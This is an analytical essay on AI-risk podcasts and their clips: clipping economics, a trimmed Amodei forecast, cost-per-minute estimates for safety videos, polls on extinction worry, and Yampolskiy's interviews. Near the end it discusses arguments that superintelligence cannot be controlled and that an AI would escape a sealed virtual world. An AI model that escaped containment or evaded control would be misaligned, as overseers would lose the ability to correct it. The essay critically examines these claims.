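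OpenAI paid $200 million for TBPN, a video podcast with only about 7,000 views per episode, according to MediaCat's *Clipping is a shoo-in media trend of the year*. TBPN's clips get hundreds of thousands of views, so most of its audience probably knows the show from clips.

### Who cuts the clips, and who pays

Shows make many clips themselves. Joe Rogan's clips are self-contained segments with a complete thought or joke, and Sounds Profitable, a podcast trade body, distinguishes them from trailers. YouTube made clipping easier in November 2026, when it began letting creators turn part of a long video into a vertical Short, as Southern (2026) reports in *YouTube's Clips Tool Turns Podcast Episodes Into Shorts*.

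Fans make clips too. *X adds video clipping* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in the same month, X began letting any user cut 5 to 60 seconds from videos at least two minutes long. Both the clip's creator and the original account can earn money from the views. Each clip links to the full video and shows where the passage comes from, so a suspicious viewer can check the context. But a show's producers cannot turn the feature off, and they can remove an unfair clip only by deleting their own video.

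Other clippers are freelancers who may have no connection to the show. Emrah Bayraktar, who runs a network of 40,000 clippers, told Michigan Public that their average age is between 16 and 24. Clients advertise a price per view on online marketplaces, and clippers often post dozens of copies of the same moment on several platforms, hoping one will spread.

Most reported rates for clippers are around a dollar per 1,000 views. The team of MrBeast, the most popular YouTuber, paid 50 cents in one campaign, according to Bloomberg's *Paid Armies of ‘Clippers’ Boost Internet Stars Like MrBeast* (2025). An agency called Clipping pays 30 cents to $1.50, according to TheWrap's *Clipping Viral Social Videos Has Become Big Business*. One AI start-up offered $25. At a dollar per 1,000 views, a misleading clip with 5 million views earns $5,000, a hundred times as much as a careful one with 50,000. TheWrap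 also reports that many clips are designed to look as if fans made them.

In April 2026, a marketplace ran one such campaign, offering $1.20 per 1,000 views for clips of Rogan discussing AI with guests such as the actor Bradley Cooper. The clips had to mention Perplexity, an AI company that sponsors his show. Mia Sato of The Verge, whose story is quoted in Longreads (2026), found that clippers had to label these posts as sponsored, which many campaigns do not require. Perplexity said it did not know about the marketplace, but stopped responding when Sato asked it to confirm that it had not authorized any clipping. Whoever funded the campaign, it paid for passages that promoted a product, so clippers had no reason to choose ones in which Rogan worried about AI.

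Groups that warn about AI also spend money on video, but they mostly pay established creators to make new videos. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own channel in 2025 and early 2026, while one video it paid another channel to make got 1.6 million.

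### How clippers choose a passage

*Clip the Moment, Not the Topic* (PodSubs, 2026) advises podcasters to look for a reversal, an exact number or an admission, and to open on the strongest sentence even if it comes nine minutes into the segment. AI interviews are full of such moments. A p(doom) is an exact number, and Sam Altman's story about feeling useless next to his own model is an admission. The reasoning behind a p(doom) is much harder to clip because it takes several steps and the early ones are not surprising. Opening on the strongest sentence also cuts whatever the guest said to set it up.

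Even people who make clips to spread warnings about AI are limited by what viewers will watch. Michaël Trazzi, who hosts an AI safety podcast called *The Inside View*, began posting daily clips from other people's interviews on TikTok in the summer of 2025. By August, a clip of Altman explaining that a court could obtain people's ChatGPT conversations had 600,000 views, while one of Daniel Kokotajlo discussing a fast takeoff had 55,000.

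### What an edit did to Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei's 2024 interview with Lex Fridman opens with a montage that includes a trimmed version of Amodei's forecast of when AI will be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. The table compares the montage with his complete answer, which comes later in the interview.

| What Amodei said | In the montage? |
|---|---|
| Recent trends point to 2026 or 2027 | Kept |
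| People will quote the years without his caveats | Cut |
| This way of estimating is "totally unscientific" | Cut |
| Too little data, too few chips or a disaster in Taiwan could derail progress | Cut |
| He does not fully believe that the trend will continue in a straight line | Cut |
| A mild delay is most likely | Cut |
| It might still not happen for 100 years | Kept |
| The scenarios in which it takes that long are rapidly becoming fewer | Kept |

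The worst omission is Amodei's best guess, a mild delay beyond 2026 or 2027. Without it, those years sound like his prediction. The montage keeps his most dramatic caveat, about 100 years, but he took most of it back in the next sentence.

The montage then jumps to a later part of the interview, where Amodei calls the abuse of power "very frightening." He was talking about people using AI to dominate others, but placing the remark straight after the forecast makes him sound more alarmed about the date than he was.

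The editor may not have meant to mislead anyone. Amodei said "totally unscientific" in the middle of a sentence that he then restarted, and cutting it makes him sound more fluent. The editor did not change any of his words, so a fact-checker who looked only for false quotations would find nothing wrong.

### Putting a price on a minute

Clips reach more people and interviews tell them more, so a funder with a limited budget has to decide how much each is worth. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to calculate it. Austin Chen works at Manifund, a platform that funds AI safety projects including videos, and Marcus Abramovitch helps to distribute its grants. They wanted a measure like those that charity evaluators use to compare health programs, and chose the number of quality-adjusted minutes that each dollar buys:

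*views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message*

The first three terms give the total minutes watched. Abramovitch collected views and lengths from YouTube with a script and assumed that people watched 33% of each video, unless the creator sent better data. The other three terms are judgments:

- Audience quality is 1 for a person chosen at random from the whole world, and higher for people with more influence or useful skills. An audience consisting only of the US president might score a billion.
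- Fidelity measures how well a video conveys an important message, relative to the explainers of Robert Miles, a veteran AI safety YouTuber. If ten minutes of a video are worth one minute of Miles, its fidelity is 0.1.
- Alignment of message runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the message matches what the person doing the scoring wants people to hear. (It has nothing to do with aligning AI.)

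Costs include the creator's unpaid time, and income from advertisements and sponsors reduces them.

Good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, so an adjusted hour cost 20 to 40 cents. For comparison, paying people the average global wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar. Excluding production costs, a Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 8 minutes per dollar, or 24 after adjusting for its mostly American audience.

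Abramovitch concluded that the best value came from well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes and from channels that earn money, while long podcasts and short clips did worse. One of the two best earners, *The Cognitive Revolution*, is itself a long interview podcast. Subtracting its $500,000 in revenue from its estimated costs of $750,000 tripled its score. Sponsors might not pay a new podcast nearly as much.

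The ranking includes none of the biggest shows that interview people about AI. Chen wanted to include Dwarkesh Patel because of his influential audience, but Abramovitch thought too few of his episodes were about AI safety. The results therefore come from small, specialized channels and may not apply to Joe Rogan's or Steven Bartlett's shows.

These figures are costs and don't measure what an hour of viewing achieves. Ad prices give one estimate of its value. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, wrote in the comments that he earned about $7 per 1,000 views on a 40-minute video and $4 on a 10-minute one. If people watched a third of each, that comes to roughly 3 cents per hour watched for the longer video and 7 cents for the shorter one. He said sponsors pay five to ten times as much, and that a view of a short clip is worth a tenth to a hundredth of a view of a long video. These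 prices reflect how likely viewers are to buy something, which is only loosely related to how well they understand an argument.

### Trazzi's objections

Trazzi disputed his own score in the comments under *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025), the version of the study on the Effective Altruism Forum. Three of his objections were to the data, and all three corrections favor clips over podcasts. He said the study's figure for minutes spent watching his TikTok clips was about ten times too low, because Abramovitch had estimated it from views. The study had also credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views, which was the total for the institute's whole channel. Trazzi counted about 1 million for the podcast. He added that people watched 12% of his own most popular podcasts, not 33%.

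The dispute over fidelity is harder to settle. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's clips a fidelity score of 0.1, saying that excerpts from other people's podcasts do not "do a great job of getting a message across." The podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* got 0.5. Trazzi scored his ten most successful clips individually, weighted the scores by minutes watched, and arrived at 0.9. He argued that a clip of two to four minutes can make a point more crisply than an average minute of podcast. Another commenter found 0.9 implausible for anything on TikTok, where most people are idly scrolling. Trazzi then halved his score to 0.45 because he did not want to rate a clip above *The Cognitive Revolution*.

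Trazzi cited a clip of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as evidence that viewers are attentive. The clip had 1.4 million views. TikTok reported that 15.5% of viewers watched all of it, and 11,000 people, or about 0.8%, began following Trazzi's account. He considered this proper engagement. But only 18% were still watching halfway through, so 82% would have missed any qualification in the second half.

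Trazzi also scored his audience 3, compared with the study's 2, because most of his viewers were over 35 and many lived in rich countries. His three quality scores multiply to about 1, compared with 0.1 in the study. Using Abramovitch's cost estimate, his corrected data showed 160 minutes per dollar before these adjustments. With the study's weights, that falls to 16 adjusted minutes, fewer than the study estimates for a Super Bowl advertisement, but with Trazzi's it stays at about 160, as good as a channel the study recommends.

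Both men had reasons to prefer their own answer. Trazzi was asking funders for $2,000 a week to make clips, and Abramovitch had already criticized that project as wasteful spending. Neither tested what viewers had understood. A researcher could test this by showing some people a clip and others the full passage, then asking both groups what the speaker expects to happen.

Until then, 0.45 seems too high for most clips. Trazzi's total came mainly from longer excerpts, and he described 10-to-20-second excerpts as low in fidelity. X's tool limits clips to one minute.

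### An illustrative comparison

Suppose a two-hour interview gets 300,000 views and people watch 40% of it on average, while a one-minute clip gets 5 million views and people watch half. These numbers are invented, and the comparison assumes the interview and the clip have equal audience quality and alignment of message.

| | Minutes watched | Fidelity | Adjusted minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 14.4 million | 0.5 | 7.2 million |
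| Clip, Abramovitch's weight | 2.5 million | 0.1 | 0.25 million |
| Clip, Trazzi's weight | 2.5 million | 0.45 | 1.125 million |

The interview scores about 29 times as high as the clip with Abramovitch's weight and 6 times as high with Trazzi's. It would still score higher if the clip had the same fidelity, so their disagreement doesn't affect which format ranks first.

Other assumptions affect the comparison. One interview can produce many clips, and it would take seven as successful as this one to overtake the interview at Trazzi's weight, or 29 at Abramovitch's. If people watched only 12% of the interview, as with Trazzi's podcasts, it would take two clips at his weight or nine at Abramovitch's. But the study scored the audiences of technical podcasts at 6 and Trazzi's TikTok audience at 2, and applying those scores would triple the interview's lead.

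The biggest assumption is that every minute counts equally. If the goal is for as many people as possible to hear of the danger at all, the clip comes out ahead by 17 to 1. Several commenters thought the first minute matters much more than the hundredth. One of them, Michael Dickens, ranked the study's channels by views per dollar, and Trazzi's TikTok account came first by a factor of six. When Dickens instead used the geometric mean of views and minutes, the account came fifth out of ten.

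Abramovitch partly agreed. He said he would rather have five or six million people watch an hour than 100 million watch two minutes, but was unsure about four million. On those numbers, a minute of short video is worth between 1.2 and 1.8 times as much as a minute of long video with equally good content. That adjustment is too small to reverse the example, and it reflects only his preference. A campaign that wants voters to recognize an issue could reasonably choose clips, while one that wants researchers to change careers could choose interviews.

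### Do people go on to the full interview?

In a survey described in *The Podcast Atlas, Part 3* (Webster, 2026), 30% of podcast listeners who watch clips said that clips often or always lead them to watch a specific episode. Including those who said "sometimes" raises the figure to 81%, but Webster warns against treating this as a conversion rate. Podcast companies sponsored the research, and respondents may misremember what they did. More seriously, the survey covers only podcast listeners, so it leaves out people who watch clips but never listen to podcasts, like the strangers who recognized Elson.

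In a newsletter poll reported in The Podcast Host's *Are Video Clips Stealing Your Podcast Listeners?*, 74% of podcasters said clips encourage people to listen to full episodes and 26% said clips discourage it. One respondent guessed that only 1 or 2% of viewers leave the platform to listen. The Podcast Host expects YouTube to do better than TikTok or Instagram because a Short can link directly to the full episode on the same site. The people Webster surveyed most often cited a mention by the creator and an on-screen title (43% each) as signs that a longer version exists, but someone paid by the view has little reason to add either.

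Even if only a very small share of clip viewers go on to the interview, it could matter. If 1% of the 5 million people who saw the clip in the example went on to watch 40% of the interview, they would spend a total of 2.4 million minutes on it, almost as long as all viewers together spent watching the clip.

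## Do these interviews change what listeners believe or do?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a real podcast episode changes listeners' beliefs or behavior. The closest thing to a test was an hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026, which made newcomers more worried about AI existential risk. But that was a live audience, and nobody followed up with them.

Four kinds of evidence help answer this question. Comments and reviews show which reactions exist but not how common they are. Surveys of podcast listeners show how they think podcasts affect them. Opinion polls show whether the general public has changed its mind, but not why. Experiments can isolate the effect of a message, though the message is usually much shorter than a podcast.

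### How people react

People who comment are a small and unrepresentative share of the audience. Geoffrey Hinton's interview on *The Diary of a CEO* has at least 9.2 million views, so even 46,000 comments from different people would equal only 0.5% of that. Commenters also tend to have strong feelings or special knowledge. Many who discussed Eliezer Yudkowsky's interviews on LessWrong already knew his arguments, unlike most of Lex Fridman's listeners.

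Alarm is one of a few reactions that keep appearing, and polls give a rough idea of how common they are among the public. The *Bankless* hosts wrote that Yudkowsky had sent them into an existential crisis. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults in the spring how they felt about advances in AI, 23% chose "scared" from a list, 54% chose "cautious," and 11% were indifferent.

Another possible effect is fatalism. In a *Politico* poll of 2,064 adults on September 13–15, 2026, 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). People who are that sure have little reason to think anything would help, although some of them may also have been among the 48% who wanted to pause development.

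Many people distrust the speaker's motives. In the same poll, 26% thought AI leaders who warn of extinction were marketing their products, while about half thought they were sincere. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If both polls are accurate, at least a fifth of Americans distrust these executives but believe their warnings are sincere. Young adults have become especially suspicious of companies. Gallup (2026) found that the share of people under 30 who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year.

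Others dismiss the danger because they doubt that AI will ever be smart enough. Android Central (2025) reported that 61% of 1,770 adults surveyed in October 2025 thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence. Yet most respondents thought AI would probably destroy humanity someday, so at least a tenth gave both answers. Both could be true, since a machine need not be smarter than people to kill them, but it seems more likely that many respondents had not thought much about either question.

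One interview can produce all of these reactions because people interpret it using ideas they already have. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, describe several of these ideas, or frames, including AI as a tool and AI as a humanlike mind. They warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote because people rely on familiar frames. They interviewed AI professionals, though, and podcast listeners may think differently.

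### What listeners say about podcasts

The most relevant survey of listeners dates from December 2022, two months before the *Bankless* episode. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,132 American adults and found that, among those who heard news on podcasts, 31% trusted it more than news from other sources, 15% trusted it less, and most trusted it about the same. Over a third of podcast listeners said a podcast had led them to try a lifestyle change, such as a new exercise routine.

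This suggests that hosts can influence behavior, at least when they recommend something a listener can do alone. But people are poor judges of what changed their minds. Pew also did not ask about AI, and a host such as Steven Bartlett who persuades listeners to take up running might not persuade them to do anything about superintelligence.

### Has the public become more worried?

YouGov has been asking Americans since 2023 how concerned they are that AI might wipe out humanity. The table combines those who were "very" and "somewhat" concerned.

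| Date | Concerned | Adults surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 |
| November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | 1,099 |

The first figure comes from a three-question poll by YouGov, the second from YouGov (2023), and the third from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* In 2026, the question was the last of 30 that YouGov published from a long survey, which may have affected the answers.

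Nearly all the interviews described so far came out in those three years, and public concern ended up where it began, so a large and lasting effect on the whole country is unlikely. The interviews could still have had a smaller effect that something else canceled out. For instance, people may have become less afraid of AI as they got used to ChatGPT.

Two Pew surveys happen to span the busiest year for these interviews. The first ended on June 15, 2025, the day before Bartlett released Hinton's episode. Over the following year, Roman Yampolskiy, Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Yudkowsky also warned of extinction on popular shows. When Pew Research Center (2026) repeated its question in late June 2026, 52% of adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 50%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

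National averages can hide changes within groups. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals were concerned in 2023 and 61% in September 2026. The share of conservatives who were concerned barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Joe Rogan's audience leans right, so a large effect from his show should have appeared among conservatives. However, most conservatives don't listen to him, and President Trump may have reassured conservatives by dismissing the danger.

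Pollsters asked about extinction repeatedly after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, but some of the results can't be compared with each other or with an earlier poll because the questions differed. In early June, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. In mid-September, 63% of adults told *Politico*'s pollsters that there was at least a moderate risk, and by the end of the month 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could reasonably call it unlikely, moderate and concerning, so these figures don't show that opinion changed suddenly.

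The wording of a single question can also inflate concern. In *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that YouGov's wording had done so. Quinnipiac repeated one question from March, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reached a different conclusion, based on a poll conducted on September 18–21.

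Even a clear rise in worry that month would be weak evidence that podcasts caused it. Fox News released an episode of Bret Baier's podcast about Coxon two days after he resigned, when CBS News and NPR had already covered him (Markey, 2026, *One on One*). Someone who became more worried could have heard the same warning from several sources in a week.

### An interview in front of an audience

The Harvard event resembled a podcast in some ways. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then interviewed him for 35 minutes and raised objections, including the argument that models trained on human writing may be easier to align. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

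Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at both ends of the evening. They asked for the probability that AI will cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. That sounds dramatic, but the average rose by only 6 percentage points, to about 57%, and 61% of people gave the same answer twice. The people who knew least about the subject moved the most:

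| Previous knowledge of AI risk arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The expert result comes from two people. The trend across the other groups is stronger. If it holds for podcasts, an episode of *The Diary of a CEO* would change more minds per thousand listeners than an episode of the *Dwarkesh Podcast*.

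But the study had no comparison group, and people who had just heard Soares speak may have felt pressure to agree with him. Soares was also measuring his own persuasiveness. The audience was unusual even before he began, since the median answer AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Podcast listeners also choose what they hear, so comparing them with non-listeners would exaggerate an interview's effect.

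The event also made people more confident, especially those who had known only a little beforehand. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that the audience gained clarity, but they did not test whether anyone could explain the argument, so people may have become more confident without understanding it better.

### What randomized experiments have found

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi avoided self-selection by randomly assigning what people read. In three survey experiments published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks without reducing their concern about current harms.

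*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as evidence against a simple version of the distraction objection, in which one worry replaces another in a person's mind. The experiments do not rule out that extinction warnings draw money and regulators' attention away from other problems.

A headline takes seconds to read, so these experiments are better evidence about the effects of Bartlett's episode titles than about the effects of the conversations. Listening to a guest for two hours could have a larger effect, because listeners come to trust the guest, or a smaller one, because they also hear the guest's doubts.

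### Does dread lead to action?

Most voters who expect extinction don't treat AI as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes the June poll of 3,008 registered voters. In that poll, 27% thought extinction was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. 25% of voters thought extinction was likely and left AI off their list. The remaining 2% or so who listed it were only around one in thirteen of those who expected extinction.

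Some of these voters may not care, but others may have given up, think extinction is decades away, or see no candidate who would do anything about it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum drew a comparison with climate change, saying that over half of young people in one survey thought humanity was doomed, but European green parties had not seen a surge in support.

Research on other dangers suggests that fear can lead to action. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined nearly 250 samples of people who had seen frightening messages, many of them about health. The messages generally made people more likely to act, and worked better when they also told people what they could do. The second finding is discouraging for interviews about AI, because Hinton could suggest only that Bartlett's listeners pressure their governments.

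A message's effect also depends on what it asks people to do. In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a test of 11 ways of communicating about climate change, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. Messages that provoked negative emotions increased information sharing the most, but none of the 11 got people to do more tedious work to have trees planted. If messages about AI work similarly, a frightening interview may spread widely without persuading many listeners to do anything harder than share it.

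Expressing support for a policy takes even less effort than sharing, and the level of support depends on the choices offered. In the *Politico* poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping until someone can evaluate the systems' safety. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans also preferred slowing AI to stopping it.

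The *Bankless* hosts acted on their fear by taking up AI risk as a cause, but unlike most listeners, they already had a show on which to do it.

### How to measure the effect of one episode

A researcher could measure how Hinton's episode affects listeners by randomly choosing whom to invite to hear it. Suppose 3,000 podcast listeners who have not heard the episode join a study. They first answer questions about AI and several unrelated subjects, so that the purpose is not obvious. The researcher then pays a randomly chosen half to listen to Hinton and the other half to listen to an equally long episode of *The Diary of a CEO* about running a business. Both groups hear the same host and are exposed to the same news, so any difference between them beyond chance should come from the episode.

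A third group could hear an episode about AI that never mentions extinction, to separate the effect of Hinton's warning from the effect of just thinking about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used this kind of comparison with AI experts. Each expert read either a passage by Russell, Leopold Aschenbrenner or the computer scientist Bill Joy, or a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

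Everyone would answer the questions again the next day and six weeks later, because persuasion often fades. When David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month in 2020, some of their opinions changed, but the changes had largely disappeared two months later. Keeping people in the study is feasible. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March, and 93% of them answered again that summer.

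Besides asking participants for a p(doom), the researcher should test their understanding by asking what Hinton expects to happen and why, and check for fatalism by asking whether they think anything can be done. To measure action, the researcher could let participants donate part of their payment or follow a link to write to a member of Congress.

Not everyone would listen, and those who finished the episode might have been more worried to begin with. The researcher should therefore compare everyone invited to hear Hinton with everyone invited to hear the other episode. Suppose 48% of the first group and 42% of the second are concerned about extinction after six weeks. Then the invitation raised concern by 6 points, give or take about 4. If 60% of the first group listened, and the invitation had no effect on the rest, the episode raised concern among its listeners by 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 points.

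Changes in behavior would be harder to detect. If the episode increased the share of people who wrote to Congress from 2% to 3%, the researcher would need nearly 4,000 people in each group to have a good chance of noticing the increase.

People who are paid to listen may also react differently from those who choose the show. The researcher could address this by first asking participants which of several episodes they would pick, then analyzing separately those who picked Hinton. Nearly everyone would already have heard something about AI, since 78% of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center they had heard at least a moderate amount. The study would therefore measure the effect of an additional warning rather than a first one.

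Paying 3,000 people $30 each to listen would cost $90,000, less than the Future of Life Institute planned to spend each month on videos about AI.

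## Does the long interview favor nuance or spectacle?

No experiment has shown how a podcast about AI affects its listeners, but anyone can read a transcript and see what the listeners heard. People who praise long interviews for their nuance, or dismiss them as spectacle, seldom define either word. A useful definition should let two people read the same transcript and reach the same verdict. By that standard, an interview has nuance if the guest:

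- says how uncertain a claim is
- gives reasons for it
- answers objections to it
- keeps different risks apart, such as losing a job, losing control of AI and dying.

Spectacle means vivid claims without reasons, exact dates without support, and sensational subjects that have little to do with AI. One interview can contain plenty of both nuance and spectacle.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is a good test case because he gave much the same warning on three big shows in about 15 months. He talked to Lex Fridman in June 2024, Joe Rogan on July 3, 2025, and Steven Bartlett that September. Differences between the interviews should come mostly from the hosts and producers, although AI also advanced over those months.

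### Why Yampolskiy thinks control is impossible

Yampolskiy once hoped to solve the problem himself. In 2011 he proposed that developers prove mathematically that their systems were safe, but he later decided that proofs would never get them to 100%, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, concluded that the best anyone can hope for is "Safer AI," which is not safe enough when humanity's existence is at stake. In the interviews, his argument goes roughly like this:

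1. Somebody has to check that a superintelligence is safe, and any checker can be wrong. A program that does the checking needs checking too, and so on without end.
2. The check would have to cover the physical world and what people want, which nobody knows how to describe in a proof. It would also have to stay valid while the system learns and rewrites its own code.
3. Some chance of a serious mistake therefore always remains.
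4. A superintelligence would make an enormous number of decisions for as long as it existed.
5. A single mistake could kill everyone, and nobody would get a second try.

Yampolskiy gave Rogan a numerical example, according to Speak's automated transcript, *#2345*. He said that if a system makes a billion decisions a minute and gets one in a billion wrong, people are "screwed" within ten minutes. If each decision independently has a probability *p* of being a mistake, the chance of no mistakes in *n* decisions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*pn*). After ten minutes in his example, *pn* is 10, so the chance of avoiding every mistake is about 0.005%.

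The arithmetic is right, but it covers all mistakes, and most software errors are harmless or get fixed. To predict extinction, Yampolskiy needs to know how often a system would make a mistake that nobody could survive or undo, which his impossibility argument does not establish.

If the risk of such a mistake stayed at 1% a year, the total risk would be 63% over a century and would take more than 900 years to reach 99.99%. Reaching 99.99% within 100 years, the period Fridman asked about, would require a risk of nearly 9% every year. But if safety work halved the risk every year, starting from 1%, the total would stay below 2% forever, even though AI would never be completely safe.

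The argument's main weakness is that it shows, at most, that the risk can never be zero, while a prediction of near-certain doom needs a reason to think the risk is large and will stay large. Yampolskiy offers some reasons. He says that ten times the computing power reliably produces better AI, but ten times the money does not produce ten times the safety. He also says no lab claims to have a safety method that would work at every level of intelligence. These are serious points, but they describe the current state of research, which could improve.

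His first step is also too strong. A short, simple program can check a mathematical proof far too long for any person to follow, so a checker does not have to be as complicated as what it checks. The second step is harder to answer, because even a perfect proof would not protect anyone if it relied on a bad description of the world.

### Where the 99.9% came from

Yampolskiy is famous for his extreme p(doom), but he did not state the figure himself in his interviews with Fridman or Rogan. Fridman gave it as "99.99 and many more nines percent" in his introduction. When Fridman asked him for a probability, Yampolskiy compared controlling AI permanently to building a perpetual motion machine. Rogan told him that his p(doom) was 99.9, and he called this "another way of saying we can't control superintelligence indefinitely."

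Yampolskiy's 99.9% figure is a poor estimate of the chance of extinction. He told both hosts that people might lose control and survive, like animals in a zoo, and he told Rogan that they might be quite happy there. If so, some of the 99.9% must cover futures in which people are still alive, but neither host asked him how much.

Near the end of the interview, Rogan asked about the tiny remaining chance of escape. Yampolskiy said it was "actually me being wrong about my proofs." But a year earlier he had told Fridman that mathematicians sometimes find errors in theorems they have accepted for centuries, and he also told Rogan that other researchers had not really engaged with his impossibility claim. Both are reasons for him to leave much more room for error.

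Yampolskiy had a better argument, which doesn't require proof that control is impossible. When Fridman doubted that AI would soon make its own decisions, Yampolskiy conceded that Fridman might be right but asked what probability he would give it. He said that even a 10% chance of being wrong was too much when the bet was all of humanity.

### The same guest on three shows

| | Fridman | Rogan | Bartlett |
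|---|---|---|---|
| Title | "Dangers of Superintelligent AI" | Episode number and guest's name | "These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030!" |
| Most prominent number | 99.99% and more, from the host | 99.9%, from the host | 99% unemployment, from the guest |
| An objection from the host | Progress is gradual, so people will see danger coming | Tech investors call this fearmongering | People could unplug it |
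| Time on simulation theory | About 6 of 135 minutes | About 30 of 134 minutes | Roughly 10 of 90 minutes |

Fridman's interview is strongest when Yampolskiy answers objections. Fridman repeatedly suggested that each model gives developers a sense of what the next one can do, and said he could not see how a system that helps people write emails could be followed by one that destroys civilization. Yampolskiy answered that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and can test only for abilities they think of. He compared this to meeting someone who can multiply 20-digit numbers in their head, a skill nobody would discover without asking.

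Fridman also suggested waiting until AI does some visible damage, when engineers and regulators would respond. Yampolskiy compares small accidents to vaccines. He thinks that if an AI killed 12 people, everyone else would see that they had survived and carry on, less worried than before. That may happen, but plane crashes have often led to stricter rules.

In the best exchange, Fridman proposed building an AI that constantly questions whether it is doing harm, and Yampolskiy said this could backfire. An AI that wasn't sure the studio cameras were recording might add a second camera, then a third, until it had turned the whole world into cameras. Fridman replied that such an AI would also doubt whether it needed so many cameras. Within about a minute of the proposal, Yampolskiy had accepted a more precise claim, that the result would depend on how much the AI valued recording the interview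 compared with not destroying the universe.

Fridman came close to the main weakness in Yampolskiy's argument when he contrasted the mathematical claim that nobody can prove a complex program completely safe with the small amount of damage AI had done so far. But he did not ask why the lack of a proof should make disaster almost certain. Yampolskiy also did badly when Fridman asked him to make the case that Yann LeCun is right. He said he couldn't, although he soon agreed with LeCun about the past benefits of open-source software.

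Rogan mostly accepted the argument for doom. After 18 minutes he said they could just stop there. His best opportunity to challenge the argument came when he mentioned that Marc Andreessen and others call it fearmongering about a worst case. Yampolskiy agreed that it was a worst case and said that computer scientists and cryptographers normally study worst cases. They do, because an attacker will look for the weakest point in a code. But the possibility of a worst case doesn't establish how likely it is, which is what p(doom) is supposed to measure. Instead of raising this, Rogan asked how AI might kill everyone.

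Rogan was much harder to persuade about simulation theory, the idea that the world is a computer simulation. Yampolskiy argued that if people will someday run billions of simulated worlds with conscious inhabitants, most conscious beings will live in one, so he and Rogan probably do too. Rogan objected that there must be a time before anyone has built the first simulation, and asked why that time could not be now. Yampolskiy said it could be, but that this was statistically much less likely. Rogan was still raising the same objection more than an hour later.

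By the definitions above, this was sensational but also fairly nuanced, since Yampolskiy gave reasons and Rogan tested them. The subject also has some relevance to AI risk. Researchers have proposed studying a dangerous AI in a sealed virtual world, and Yampolskiy told both hosts that a smart enough AI would eventually get out. Still, Rogan asked his most persistent questions about the less important subject. Listeners also learned that Yampolskiy is nearly certain of something he admits he cannot prove by experiment, which is a reason to be careful with his other near-certainties.

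The clearest spectacle came when Rogan asked what it would mean for AI to keep people alive in misery. Yampolskiy described an operation for severe epilepsy in which surgeons disconnect half of a child's brain and leave it in place, a condition he compared to permanent solitary confinement. Asked whether AI might do that to humanity, he said, "It is a possibility," but gave no reason to expect it.

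Yampolskiy handled dates better on Rogan's show than on Bartlett's. He joked to Rogan that for the last five years everyone had thought AGI was two years away, and pointed out that nobody agrees on what the term means. Two months later, he gave Bartlett predictions for 2027, 2030 and 2045, including 99% unemployment within about five years. He added the important qualification that companies often take a long time to use a technology that already works. Video phones existed in the 1970s, but few people had one until smartphones. So he was predicting that AI would be able to do nearly all jobs by 2030, but the episode was titled as if the jobs would be gone.

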